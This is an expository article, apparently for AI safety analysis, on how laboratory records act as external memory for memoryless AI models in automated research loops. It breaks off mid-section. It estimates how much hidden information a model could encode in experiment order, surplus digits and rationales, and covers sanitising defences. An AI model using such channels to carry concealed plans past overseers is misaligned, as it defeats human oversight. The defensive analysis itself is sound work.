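# Experimental records as external memory for a memoryless AI model

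## What is a memoryless model, and what does a laboratory send back to it?

A memoryless AI model keeps nothing from earlier uses, so its output depends only on its fixed weights and current input. It can still take part in a long research project if each new input includes what happened before. Some automated laboratories already work this way. A model proposes experiments, machines run them, and the proposals and results go into a record that the model reads before it proposes again. The record serves as external memory, meaning information kept outside the model that it reads later instead of storing state internally.

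Some proposals for safe AI treat the absence of memory as a protection, on the grounds that a system that retains nothing between uses will struggle to follow its own plan over weeks or months. A laboratory record can weaken this protection because it shows the system its own earlier choices at each use. How much protection remains depends on what the record contains and who decides each part of it.

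### Weights, calls and prompts

A large language model computes its output using weights, usually billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Once training ends, the weights are normally frozen, which means nobody changes them while the model is in use. A call is a single pass from input to finished output. The input, called the prompt, must fit inside the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. Engineers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

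The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as a function, $f(p) \to a$, which takes a prompt $p$ and returns an answer $a$. Anything the next call needs from this one has to be put in the next prompt. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because software adds the earlier output to each new prompt without showing the user. The textbook calls this kind of software the harness. The harness builds prompts, runs tools and tracks the task's progress. People call the model and the harness together an AI agent.

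(Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different answers. That is still memorylessness. The probabilities are the same both times, and nothing about the first answer affects the second.)

Memory might sit inside the model or in the system around it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026) gives a clear example. It starts from autoresearch, a pattern in which a language model edits a program, runs it, receives the score and tries again. An early demonstration completed about 700 experiments in two days. Each call to the model is stateless, so each prompt has to include the whole history. Over 15 experiments on a learning program's settings, the input grew from about 700 tokens to about 1,900. In another test, with 40 attempts at speeding up a piece of code, the last prompt was more than 80,000 tokens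 long.

Jabbarvaziri's alternative keeps the history in software and shows the model a summary, which in the first test contained the best score so far, the last five experiments and some notes on strategy. Total token use in that test fell from 24,465 to 2,492, with results about as good. The paper calls the new agent "stateful", which fairly describes the whole system, but the model inside it, Claude Haiku 4.5, had frozen weights in both versions. The new version changed where the history was stored and how much of it reached the prompt. In the code test, the strategy notes were one-sentence hypotheses that the model had written in earlier rounds.

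### Why designers want a model without memory

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest safety argument for statelessness. It proposes Scientist AI, a system that estimates probabilities from explanatory theories and pursues no goals in the world, and contrasts it with an agent. In the paper's account, an agent typically has a persistent internal state that holds its goals, its defining attributes and its situation in its environment, and this state changes as new observations arrive. The paper argues that this gives the agent situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, and that hidden and misaligned goals may follow.

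Their remedy is to make each query a "fresh instance". Two identical queries get identical results. Any running state the system needs to work through a long input starts from scratch with every query. This also has a practical benefit that does not depend on any theory of agency. Apart from what training put into its weights, a memoryless model has only its input to work from, and people can read, edit or withhold that input.

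In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues warn that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query, which would let the system update its knowledge from call to call. They want to avoid this, at least where the system is supposed to be purely non-agentic. They also warn that a hidden agent, which nobody built on purpose, might try to rebuild a persistent state by working out its situation from the bits of the question.

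They offer two safeguards against that. The query can omit any reference to the AI. Where that is impossible, it can stipulate that the AI is sealed off from its environment, so that the system gives probabilities for a hypothetical world in which its answer has no direct effect. Both seem reasonable for a self-contained question, such as whether a given molecule binds to a given protein, but they look weaker when the question comes with a project history. Deleting every mention of "the AI" from the history still leaves the AI's earlier choices in it, and stipulating a hypothetical world removes nothing from the input.

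*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines statelessness in more mathematical terms. It describes a Predictor $Q$ that takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ strictly between 0 and 1. The Predictor is stateless in the sense that its output depends only on the current query, not on "any internal record of queries previously evaluated", and it has no writable memory that lasts from one evaluation to the next.

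The word "internal" matters because the definition still allows a history that somebody writes into the context $x$, where it is part of the current query. The paper's own guardrail, a check that withholds answers likely to cause harm, works from a context that may include a history of past queries. The paper also allows for observations made after deployment to go into a larger dataset for a later training run, in which case the weights stay frozen only until the next version.

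The 2026 paper relies little on statelessness, which it describes as "a further mitigation" against strategies that need a persistent state. Its main argument depends on dangerous predictors being rare among those with similar training loss, and on consequence invariance, the rule that training never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its deployed outputs. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains this rule in plain language. The paper also leaves out the safety of agentic scaffolds, which are programs that call the Predictor as one component of a system that acts. A laboratory that runs whatever the model proposes and reports the results back looks much like such a scaffold.

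### One turn of the research cycle

Scientist AI is meant to do science, which involves feedback. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle with four stages. To illustrate the stages, suppose a screening laboratory is trying to find out which mixtures of ingredients make an enzyme work fastest.

The cycle starts with the measurements so far, from which the system forms competing theories and gives each a probability. For example, one theory might be that an additive helps because it stabilises the enzyme, and another that it helps only by changing the acidity of the mixture. The next step is to choose experiments that could tell the theories apart. A good experiment has high information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the competing theories. Testing mixtures that vary the additive while holding acidity constant would have high information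 gain. In the full proposal, a separately trained generator picks the experiments, favouring those with higher information gain. People then run or simulate the experiments and add the new observations to the data, and the cycle begins again. Each full cycle, from reading the record to adding results to it, is called a round.

The feedback arises in the last stage. A measured reaction rate is useless without the mixture that produced it, so the data must include the model's choice of mixture along with the measurement. Let $R_t$ be the record before round $t$, $e_t$ the experiments the model proposes and $o_t$ their outcomes. The model computes $e_t$ from $R_t$ and its frozen weights. The laboratory then adds both $e_t$ and $o_t$ to $R_t$ to make $R_{t+1}$. Unless somebody trims the record, every proposal therefore becomes part of the input to all later calls.

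This seems to conflict with the warning about feeding outputs back. Scientist AI might instead learn from the new data through further training, with no history in its prompt, but the dataset would still contain the experiments the system chose. Bengio and colleagues discuss experiments in the passage on statelessness, where their concern is that the AI might tamper with the sources of its information gain. They propose to exclude such hacking from an experiment's scope. But an experiment could be scientifically sound and also carry extra information for a later call, and ruling out tampering does not obviously address that.

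*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes nearly the same cycle as Scientist AI's for self-driving laboratories in general. These laboratories combine automated equipment with algorithms that use accumulated results to select the next experiments. Many of the algorithms are statistical optimisers that handle only numbers. Laboratories are now also using language models as interfaces to their software, documentation and protocols, and these models can use records that include prose.

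### What the record holds

Suppose the screening laboratory runs 20 rounds, and the model proposes 96 distinct test conditions in each. The model gives each concentration to four digits, but the equipment supports only two, so if the model specifies 4.137 units, the dispenser will deliver about 4.1. The model also writes a five-sentence rationale for each round. The laboratory tests every condition, adds the measurements, and shows all of this to the model in the next round.

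| Part of the record | Amount per round | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 96 distinct mixtures | The model |
| Order | One sequence of the 96 | The model, unless software re-sorts the list |
| Settings | 96 concentrations of four digits | The model writes all four digits; the equipment acts on two |
| Results | 96 measurements | Chemistry and noise, given the conditions the model chose |
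| Rationale | Five sentences | The model |
| Timestamps | Start and end of each run | The laboratory, though a slow protocol takes longer |

By the last call, the record covers 19 finished rounds and contains 1,824 conditions with their measurements, 95 sentences of rationale, and 3,648 digits that no machine ever acted on. Chemistry and the laboratory's clock mainly determine the results and timestamps. Nearly everything else is text the model wrote in earlier calls.

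Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a real laboratory of this type in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein in cell extract without living cells, and the best recipe cut the cost per gram by 40% against the previous state of the art. The model designed plates of 78 mixtures, each in four copies, and the laboratory sent back a file of protein yields. According to OpenAI, the project ran for six rounds, with the data from each used to propose the next. The imaginary laboratory ran more rounds, but each was far smaller. The real laboratory's first round covered 7,502 mixtures, about four times the imaginary laboratory's total for all 20 rounds. The model also had less freedom in its designs,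 because software rejected any that broke rules on plate layout, controls, number of copies and permitted volumes.

The laboratory sent more data back to GPT-5 as the project went on. From the fourth round, this included raw fluorescence readings, yields from the control samples, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times. Performance jumped in that round, but the team had also supplied internet access, a recent paper on the problem and better biological materials, so no one can tell how much the extra data contributed.

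GPT-5 also wrote notebook entries. In early ones, it reported that copies of the same mixture gave yields that varied by more than 40%, and staff then reformulated several stock solutions. In later ones, it suggested so many new reagents that Smith and colleagues had it rank them, bought the ones they could find and added them to the menu for later rounds. People found the advice useful and acted on it, so free text from one round changed the options in another. The study was about the cost of protein and all of this happened openly, so it is evidence about how such a loop works but not evidence of concealment.

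Other systems make the memory explicit. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent must read a log, its "primary cross-session memory", at the start of each session and add to it before submitting each experiment. In *LabBook* (2026), the model can retrieve the scores, exact code and evaluator's feedback from any past attempt. It then returns a new program and a complete rewrite of its long-term memory text. A person can read the log or the memory text to see what the model passed on, provided the words have no hidden meaning.

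A record might also contain a hidden message, which is information placed there beyond what the ordinary scientific reading conveys, and which a later call to the model can recover. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an observer does not notice it. Sanitising means changing a record before the model reads it, to destroy hidden messages while keeping the science. In the screening laboratory, the simplest way to do this would be to round every concentration to the two digits that the dispenser can deliver.

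## How can a model without state carry a plan across rounds?

In the screening laboratory, the record keeps track of how far a multi-round plan has progressed. The model's frozen weights supply a fixed rule for choosing the next experiments, and the record shows which experiments have already been run, so together they can carry out a long plan. This often requires no hidden messages, because an accurate log of experiments and results is enough.

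### The record as the state of a machine

Two formulas describe the research cycle. The first gives the proposal as a function of the record,

$$e_t = f(R_t),$$

where $f$ stands for the frozen weights together with any standing instructions in the prompt. The second gives the next record from the old one, the proposal and the results:

$$R_{t+1} = g(R_t, e_t, o_t).$$

In the simplest laboratory $g$ only adds to the record, but it could also round the numbers, drop old rounds or write a summary. Neither $f$ nor $g$ changes during the project. Putting the first formula into the second gives

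$$R_{t+1} = g(R_t, f(R_t), o_t),$$

so the next record depends only on the present record and the newest results.

Computer scientists call a system of this form a state machine. At each step, a fixed rule turns the current state and an input into the next state. Here the state is the record, the input is the set of new measurements, and the model is part of the fixed rule. The loop has a state even though it satisfies Bengio and colleagues' requirement that every query be a fresh instance.

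The idea is as old as the theory of computation. Turing (1936), quoted in Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013), considers a human clerk who breaks off from a calculation, forgets all about it and later comes back. The clerk can continue without remembering anything if each note of instructions, written in some standard form, lets the clerk "carry out one step and write the next note".

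A deterministic language model that reads inputs of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and this limits what it can compute. Schuurmans (2023) removed this limit in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory of named variables. At each step, a short program fetched the next prompt from the memory, sent it to the model and stored the values assigned in the model's output. The program did only simple text matching, so the model did most of the computing. With a set of handwritten prompts and no change to the model's weights, the system exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm given enough memory and time.

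This result concerns what such a loop can compute in principle. Schuurmans wrote the prompts and checked the model's response to every one that could occur, so the result is not evidence that a model would organise its own memory this way. A laboratory record that must fit in a context window is also finite, but a 20-round project does not need unlimited memory.

### A plan in three calls

Suppose the model's fixed rule is to screen all the available additives, then test the best one at a range of acidities, then search finely around the peak while varying the salt.

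On the first call, the model reads an empty record. The rule calls for a broad screen, so the model proposes six additives at 16 concentrations each, which makes 96 conditions. The laboratory runs them, and the mixtures with additive C react fastest.

The second call has no memory of the first, but its input contains the 96 conditions and their measured rates. The model can infer from the layout that a screen has been run but no follow-up. It compares the average rates, finds that C has the highest, and proposes testing C at 12 concentrations and eight pH levels, for another 96 conditions. This time the rates peak near 4.1 units of C at pH 7.4.

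In the third call, the model reads 192 conditions. They include a screen and a map, so the rule requires the fine search. The model finds the peak in the data and proposes 16 concentrations from 3.4 to 4.9 units, in steps of 0.1, each at six levels of salt.

The plan's content is in the model's weights and instructions, and its progress is in the record, so staff didn't have to tell the model in any of these calls about a plan from an earlier one. If they sent the third prompt to another copy of the model, that copy would apply the same rule and reach the same proposal. If they first deleted the second round from the record, the model would propose the acidity map again.

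*The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes what may be the smallest example of this kind. Its "recall task" rewards an agent for performing three actions in the right order, but the agent's view is identical at every step. With only this view, an agent that always responds the same way repeats one action three times, and an agent that chooses at random has at best a 1 in 27 chance of success. An agent that also sees a record of its own last action can solve the task with three fixed rules. It performs the first action when the record is empty, the second after the first, and the third after the second.

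### When the honest log is enough

How much does a model lose by having no memory of its own, if it can read the complete log? In terms of information, it loses nothing. Compare it with an ordinary agent that has a private internal state $s_t$. The state starts at some fixed value $s_1$ and changes after each round by a fixed rule:

$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, e_t, o_t).$$

The state after the first round depends on $s_1$ and on that round's experiments and results. Each later state depends in the same way on the state before it and on the latest round's experiments and results, so the private state is always a function of the history. A memoryless model with the whole history in its prompt can therefore start from $s_1$, apply $u$ once for each past round, arrive at the same $s_t$ and make the same proposal.

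A fixed function of the full log can therefore follow any rule of the form "after this result, propose that", however many rounds the rule spans. A call in round 12 can also rederive any conclusion that a call in round 5 drew from the record, because the later record still contains the earlier one.

The same point appears in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a memoryless policy considers only the latest observation. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite a 1994 proof that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses the whole history. A full log removes this disadvantage by making the whole history part of the latest observation.

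Engineers routinely have agents keep a progress file or log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three uses for it: tracking what the agent has done and what remains, stopping the agent from returning to approaches that have already failed, and letting a person or a later run take over. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that people can build controls to inspect and constrain this kind of memory more easily than a state inside a neural network.

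The argument does not depend on the rule being harmless, so a model could carry out a harmful plan in the same way, using only honest results. A search for hidden messages would not detect the plan, because the record would contain none. But because the model relies on the record, overseers can test it when its weights are frozen. They can write a record of rounds that have not happened yet, show it to the model and see what it proposes.

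The replay works only if the log is complete, a single call has enough compute to repeat the earlier reasoning, and that reasoning did not depend on chance. A hidden message can help when any of these conditions fails.

### What a hidden message could add

The most ordinary limit is how much computing the model can do in a round. Suppose the laboratory gives the model a large reasoning budget in round 8, and the model uses it to fit dozens of reaction models to the 672 measurements so far. It finds that two of the ingredients interfere with each other. In round 9 it has the same data but a small budget, so it cannot repeat the analysis. If it had recorded the finding in one sentence in round 8, it could still use it in round 9.

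The obvious place for that sentence is the rationale. The strategy notes in Jabbarvaziri's agent served this purpose openly. Having to recompute a conclusion therefore explains why a model would benefit from a message, but not why the message would be hidden. A hidden message would help only if the laboratory removed the rationale before the next call, or if the model did not state the conclusion openly.

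Suppose a model chooses at random between two plans that begin with the same screen, after which one studies acidity and the other studies salt. The first call picks the salt plan, but its screen would look the same under either plan, so the second call cannot tell which plan was picked and has to draw again. Kuhn's theorem, a classic result in game theory, implies that this does no harm when the log is complete. For a player who remembers everything they have seen and done, drawing a whole plan at the start gives every outcome the same probability as drawing each choice when it comes up. Once the salt experiments have begun, later calls can tell from them which plan is under way.

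With limited memory, the timing of a random draw can matter. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) treats a limited-memory strategy as a state machine. It classifies strategies by whether chance enters in the starting state, the choice of action or the update of the memory, and compares what each class can do. Picking a plan at random once and keeping to it corresponds to a random starting state, and it works only if that state is kept. A message that preserves an early draw is therefore most useful in a laboratory that trims its log.

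Trimming also creates the clearest case for leaving a message, when a fact available to an earlier call is no longer available to a later one. Many agent designs trim on purpose to save tokens. In *FlowState* (2026), software keeps the full content of earlier steps in a repository outside the prompt. When a new request arrives, the model starts with an index that gives only an identifier and a short summary for each earlier item. In the screening laboratory, staff might show the model the raw fluorescence curves once and afterwards keep only the final reaction rates. If the curves in round 4 reveal that one batch of enzyme was going bad, and the rates do not, the model cannot work this out in round 10, so the fact has to be written in a part of the record that survives the trimming.

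Sometimes an honest experiment carries such a fact anyway. In the three-call plan, the acidity map covers additive C because C won the screen. A later call with the same rule can infer from the map alone that C won, even if the laboratory has deleted the screen results. The map preserves some information about the earlier results because the model's proposal depended on them, not because anyone put a message there.

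### Remembered examples and remembered outputs

*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of memory and compares them mathematically. A "language" here is an infinite set of strings. An adversary picks a target language from a known collection and reveals its members one at a time. The learner must eventually produce only new members of that language. In a laboratory analogy, the target is the set of all mixtures that work, and the learner is a model that sees working mixtures and must propose new ones.

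The learner might remember the examples it has seen or its own past outputs. If memory is unlimited, examples are worth strictly more, because a learner with every example can reconstruct everything it ever produced, whereas many different histories of examples could have led to the same outputs. If memory is limited, past outputs become valuable, because each one in effect summarizes what the learner had seen when it produced it.

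For limited memory of examples, Kleinberg and colleagues ask how much of the target language the learner can be sure to cover when the collection contains $k$ languages. With no memory at all, the best guarantee is a fraction $1/\mu(k-1)$, where

$$\mu(z) = \binom{z}{\lfloor z/2 \rfloor}.$$

For five languages, this guarantee is one sixth of the language. A sliding window of the most recent examples does not improve it, however long the window is, because the adversary can put long runs of uninformative examples between the informative ones. The guarantee does improve if the learner can choose which examples to keep. For five languages, it rises to one third with one chosen example, one half with two, and the whole language with three. The learner reaches these fractions infinitely often, not at every step. A laboratory that lets the model mark results to keep therefore gives it a more powerful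 kind of memory than a sliding window of the last few rounds, even if the number of results is the same.

Kleinberg and colleagues next take away all the old examples and leave the learner only its most recent output. If that output is a guess at the target language, the learner can fail to identify the target exactly even with just three candidate languages. But for any finite collection of languages, it can settle on a guess that is wrong about at most finitely many strings, which no sliding window of fixed length can guarantee.

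The result changes again if the output is a string from the language. There are always infinitely many new and valid strings, and the learner's choice among them can encode everything it has seen. At the next step, the learner decodes its last output, adds the newest example and encodes the longer history in a new string. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any finite collection of languages, a learner can do this and still eventually produce only new and valid strings. They regard this as a defect in the definition, because the supposed limit on memory "only hides that information inside the representation of the last output", and do not pursue it further.

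That defect matters for a laboratory because it shows that a valid proposal can also serve as memory, provided there are many valid proposals to choose from. A reviewer who checks only that every experiment makes scientific sense could miss the stored information. However, the theorem depends on an infinite supply of strings, and 96 mixtures with four-digit concentrations can carry only a finite number of bits. The proof also constructs the code by hand and does not address whether a trained model would find one.

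### Policies with external memory

Reinforcement learning researchers began experimenting with memory outside the agent in the 1990s. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) takes the word stigmergy from the study of insects, where it describes how the results of an insect's activity stimulate further activity. One of the paper's everyday examples is leaving a book by the front door to avoid forgetting it. This changes what the person will see later, so they only need to react to the sight of the book.

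An agent with a memoryless policy can keep state in a few external bits. It observes the bits at each step and can set or clear a bit as one of its actions. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the whole system behave optimally. In one test problem, a cart drives to a loading point and back to an unloading point. The locations between them look the same in both directions, and the cart has no sensor for whether it is loaded. One bit is enough to solve this. The agent sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left.

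Peshkin and colleagues ran two learning algorithms 50 times each on a version with five locations. Most runs found the shortest solution, which takes nine steps, and kept to it, but a few later lost it. When they added a second loading point that led to a punishment, one algorithm still came close to the best policy but the other did not, which shows that a learner can fail to find a useful memory even when one exists.

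Toro Icarte and colleagues later studied why. They define an external memory by its possible states, the actions that write to it, a rule for how it changes and a starting state. The rule corresponds to $g$ in the laboratory. In one of their test problems, the agent has to press a button to switch off an invisible force before it can easily reach a reward. A single bit could record whether the force is on, but neither learning algorithm they tried learned to use it consistently. The agents did better with a buffer to which they could only add observations they had made.

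They explain that a free bit can be set to anything, whether or not it matches what happened. An agent might mark the force as off before pressing the button and then act as if it were off. A buffer that holds only real observations prevents this. By the same reasoning, choosing which true results to keep should be easier to learn than inventing a private code. This evidence comes from small agents learning from scratch by trial and error, whereas a language model starts with a lot of practice at reading and writing notes.

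In both of these studies, writing to memory is a separate action. But in the laboratory, the proposal that runs an experiment also adds an entry to the record, so the model cannot do one without the other.

### Trails as memory

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, study memory that arises as a by-product of acting. Their central concept is the artifact. An observation $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if seeing $o$ guarantees that $o'$ occurred earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page. In their simple model of reading, the folded page always comes after the unfolded one, so seeing the folded page proves that the reader saw it unfolded earlier.

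Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns a history $H$ that contains $m$ observations, at least one of them an artifact. It states that there is a shorter history $H'$, with $m-1$ observations, such that

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H').$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation. The shorter history $H'$ thus predicts the next observation as well as $H$ does. To prove this, Martin and colleagues remove from $H$ the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees. By the chain rule for mutual information, the total is what $H'$ provides plus what the removed observation adds once $H'$ is known. The removed observation adds zero because the artifact, which is still in $H'$, already determines it.

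The proof requires the artifact to show both that the earlier observation occurred and when, which seems to be a stronger condition than the definition requires. A laboratory record with numbered rounds meets this condition, since an entry for round 3 shows what happened and when, but a trail in the snow might not. The theorem also requires complete certainty, and Martin and colleagues leave weaker clues for future work. Deleting the additive screen from the three-call plan therefore illustrates the theorem only if the model's rule is perfectly reliable. If the model sometimes maps an additive that came second, the map is good evidence about the screen but not an artifact in the strict sense.

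To test whether learners benefit from artifacts, Martin and colleagues used a simulated grid of 13 by 13 cells. An agent has to find a goal while seeing only the cells around it, which are marked with faint random patterns. The shortest path to the goal is visible in one version of the grid and absent from the other. The simplest agents used between 16 and 576 learned weights for each possible action. The researchers count an agent as having moved some of its memory into the environment if it does at least as well with the path as a larger agent does without it.

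Agents with 16 weights per action that could see the path earned an average total reward of 6,467 over 30 random seeds, compared with 1,921 for agents with 64 weights and no path. By the study's measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. Some agents also benefited from a randomly drawn path and from landmarks that led nowhere, so copying a route to the goal does not explain the benefit in every case.

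The experiment closest to a laboratory record is one in which the agent's own movements leave a trail that gradually fades. The effect here was weaker:

| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

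Agents with 256 weights and their own trail beat agents with 400 weights and no trail, so they passed the study's test. But the 400-weight agents were easier to beat, because without a trail they did slightly worse than the 256-weight agents. When agents of the same size were compared, having their own trail helped modestly, and it made little difference for the smallest agents. This makes sense because a trail through places the agent has already visited is much less informative than a line drawn to the goal.

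All of these agents were still learning. Martin and colleagues' agents chose each action from the current observation alone, but their weights changed as they went, so the weights also stored experience. The agents also had thousands of steps to discover how a trail could be useful. A model with frozen weights cannot learn the habit of using its record during a project, so the habit has to come from training or from instructions in the prompt. One of the algorithms in Peshkin and colleagues' study is closer to the frozen case because it updated the weights only at the end of each trial, which left the cart's external bit as the only memory during the trial.

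### Why hidden memory tends to be append-only

A model that relies on memory outside itself may not get the latest version back, a weakness that internal memory does not have. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) examines language models that place information in their outputs and recover it when those outputs return as input, and shows that people can induce current models to do this. The outputs it considers are emails, documents and code that people save, edit and paste into new requests, perhaps days later, so the version that comes back could be the newest or a much older one.

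They conclude that such memory is append-only, meaning that a model can reliably add information to it but cannot reliably remove any. Suppose one call adds a mark to a document and a later call deletes it. If a third call receives the document without the mark, the input doesn't show whether the mark was deleted or the document is an old copy from before the mark was added, because the two versions are identical.

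This restricts the kinds of state that work. A count can go up but not down, and it gives only a lower bound. If the marks show three earlier interactions, there were at least three, but others may have left their marks in copies that never came back. A checklist also works if the model never unticks an item. An old copy may lack some ticks, but every tick in it is still correct. Salem and colleagues built their demonstrations on states like these. A plan that involves cancelling an earlier decision is harder to carry this way.

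A well-kept laboratory record removes much of this difficulty. Its rounds are numbered and dated, so a model reading 11 finished rounds can tell that an entry from round 9 is newer than one from round 6. A later entry can then cancel an earlier decision without deleting it. In a system such as LabBook, the model can also delete the decision, because it rewrites its whole memory text each time and the software supplies the latest version.

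If the record stops at round 8, the model cannot tell whether round 9 has not happened yet or somebody has removed it from the record. The laboratory staff know which is true, but the model has no other source, so it will propose round 9 in either case.

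## How much information can one round of experiments carry?

The learner in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof can store its whole history in one output because it has infinitely many valid strings to choose from. A laboratory round offers a finite number of choices, which limits how much information the model can pass to its next call. In the screening laboratory, the limit is about 1,160 bits per round. A model with its plans in its weights needs only about eight bits to record which plan it is following and how far it has got.

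### Counting choices

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by counting the messages a sender could have chosen. If there are $K$ possible messages, all equally likely, then picking one conveys

$$\log_2 K$$

bits. A choice between two messages is one bit, and a choice among 16 is four bits. A decimal digit has ten possible values, so it holds about 3.32 bits. Independent choices multiply the number of options and therefore add their bits. Two digits have 100 combinations and hold 6.64 bits.

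Information in this sense is a measure of "freedom of choice", as Weaver calls it in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, and has nothing to do with meaning. If the laboratory's rules allowed only one list of experiments and one way of writing it, the model could send no information through the list, however long it was.

The capacity of a part of the record is the largest number of bits that can pass reliably through it in one round. Shannon's example is a teletype machine with 32 symbols, which has a capacity of five bits per symbol but may send less, depending on the operator's message. Similarly, a model choosing among $K$ equally acceptable options can send at most $\log_2 K$ bits, and it may send no hidden message if it chooses for purely scientific reasons or out of habit.

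### The screening laboratory's total

The model lists 96 distinct conditions, and their order doesn't affect the chemistry. Montañez (2021), in *Permutation Encoding for Text Steganography*, gives the capacity of a list of $n$ items as $\log_2 n!$, provided that every order is equally likely. The capacity is 21.79 bits for ten items and about 498 bits for 96. Layout rules would lower it. If the laboratory fixed the positions of eight conditions, the model could arrange only the other 88, and the capacity would fall to about 446 bits.

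The surplus digits, which the dispenser ignores, hold even more. Each of the 96 concentrations has two, which gives the model 192 free digits per round, or 638 bits.

Estimating the other two parts requires assumptions. Salem and colleagues estimate that hiding information in ordinary-looking text typically yields only a few bits per sentence. At three bits per sentence, the five-sentence rationale can carry 15 bits. The model also chooses which experiments to run. Suppose 1,000 different sets of 96 conditions have nearly equal scientific value. If the model picks the final set, instead of the laboratory drawing one at random, its choice can carry about 10 bits.

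| Part of the round | Free choices | Upper bound in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Order of conditions | 96! orders | 498 |
| Surplus digits | 192 decimal digits | 638 |
| Rationale | Five sentences at an assumed 3 bits | 15 |
| Choice of experiments | An assumed 1,000 nearly equal sets | 10 |
| Total | | About 1,160 |

The first two figures are firm upper bounds because they follow from counting, but the last two depend on assumed values that may be too low. If each of the 96 conditions had one equally good substitute, there would be $2^{96}$ sets to choose from, and the choice would carry 96 bits instead of 10.

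The three-bit figure for the rationale could be further off. Weaver puts the redundancy of English at about 50%, meaning that the structure of the language determines about half of what a writer puts down. With 26 letters and a space, that leaves roughly 2.4 bits per character, so five sentences of 100 characters each could hold nearly 1,200 bits. A rationale that must explain these particular mixtures has less freedom than English in general, but purpose-built software can use almost all the freedom there is. The method in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) used about 100% of the available entropy, the unpredictability in a language model's choice of words, when hiding messages of up to 8,192 bits. Such software steers each word choice from outside the model, whereas the three-bit figure is a guess about what a model can do without that help.

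### Noise, editing and mistakes

A reader who receives a damaged message learns less than the sender put in. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, use Shannon's theory to analyse communication paths that exist in a computer system contrary to its design. If $X$ is what the sender puts in and $Y$ is what the reader gets, the information that passes is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here $H(X)$ is the reader's uncertainty about $X$ before seeing $Y$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Capacity is the largest $I$ that the sender can reach by changing how often it uses each option. For example, if one bit in ten arrives flipped, the capacity is about 0.53 bits of information per bit sent.

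Measurement noise does not affect the order of the conditions or the surplus digits if the laboratory copies the model's proposal into the record. If the laboratory instead logged the concentration it measured in each well, dispensing errors would obscure the third and fourth digits.

If the laboratory rounds every concentration to two digits, the 638 bits disappear, and if software sorts the list into a standard order, the 498 bits disappear too. Together, these edits remove about 98% of the total and leave 25 bits.

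A model may also make mistakes when it writes or reads a message. Salem and colleagues asked models to carry an eight-bit state from input to output while updating it. GPT-5.2, with a large reasoning budget, got 97% of the individual bits right, but all eight right only 81% of the time. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 84.5% and 30%. If the errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, the formula would give about 6.4 usable bits out of eight for GPT-5.2 and three for GPT-4o. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that purpose-built methods also make errors, at rates of about 5% to 10% when extracting messages of just 128 bits from text by three language models.

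Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, separated the writer's errors from the reader's. They gave three models short messages to hide in 7,200 texts. Under one rule, in 337 of 400 cases, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a text too short to hold the message. In 168 other texts across the whole experiment, a checking program could reconstruct the message but the model reading the text could not.

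The reading model may also guess. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in texts that Gemini-3.5-Flash had already read correctly, the model returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in only four. It still read "media molds us" after the first word was changed to "meeia". But when "virtual care here" was changed to "virtual case here", which also makes sense, it returned the altered message. This kind of guessing can repair a damaged English phrase, but it could corrupt an arbitrary string of digits. A real model may therefore recover fewer than 638 bits from the surplus digits.

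### Results as a channel

The model chooses the experiments that produce the measurements, though it does not write the measurements itself. A mixture with no enzyme will give a rate near zero, so a model that includes such a mixture can predict roughly what number will appear in the record.

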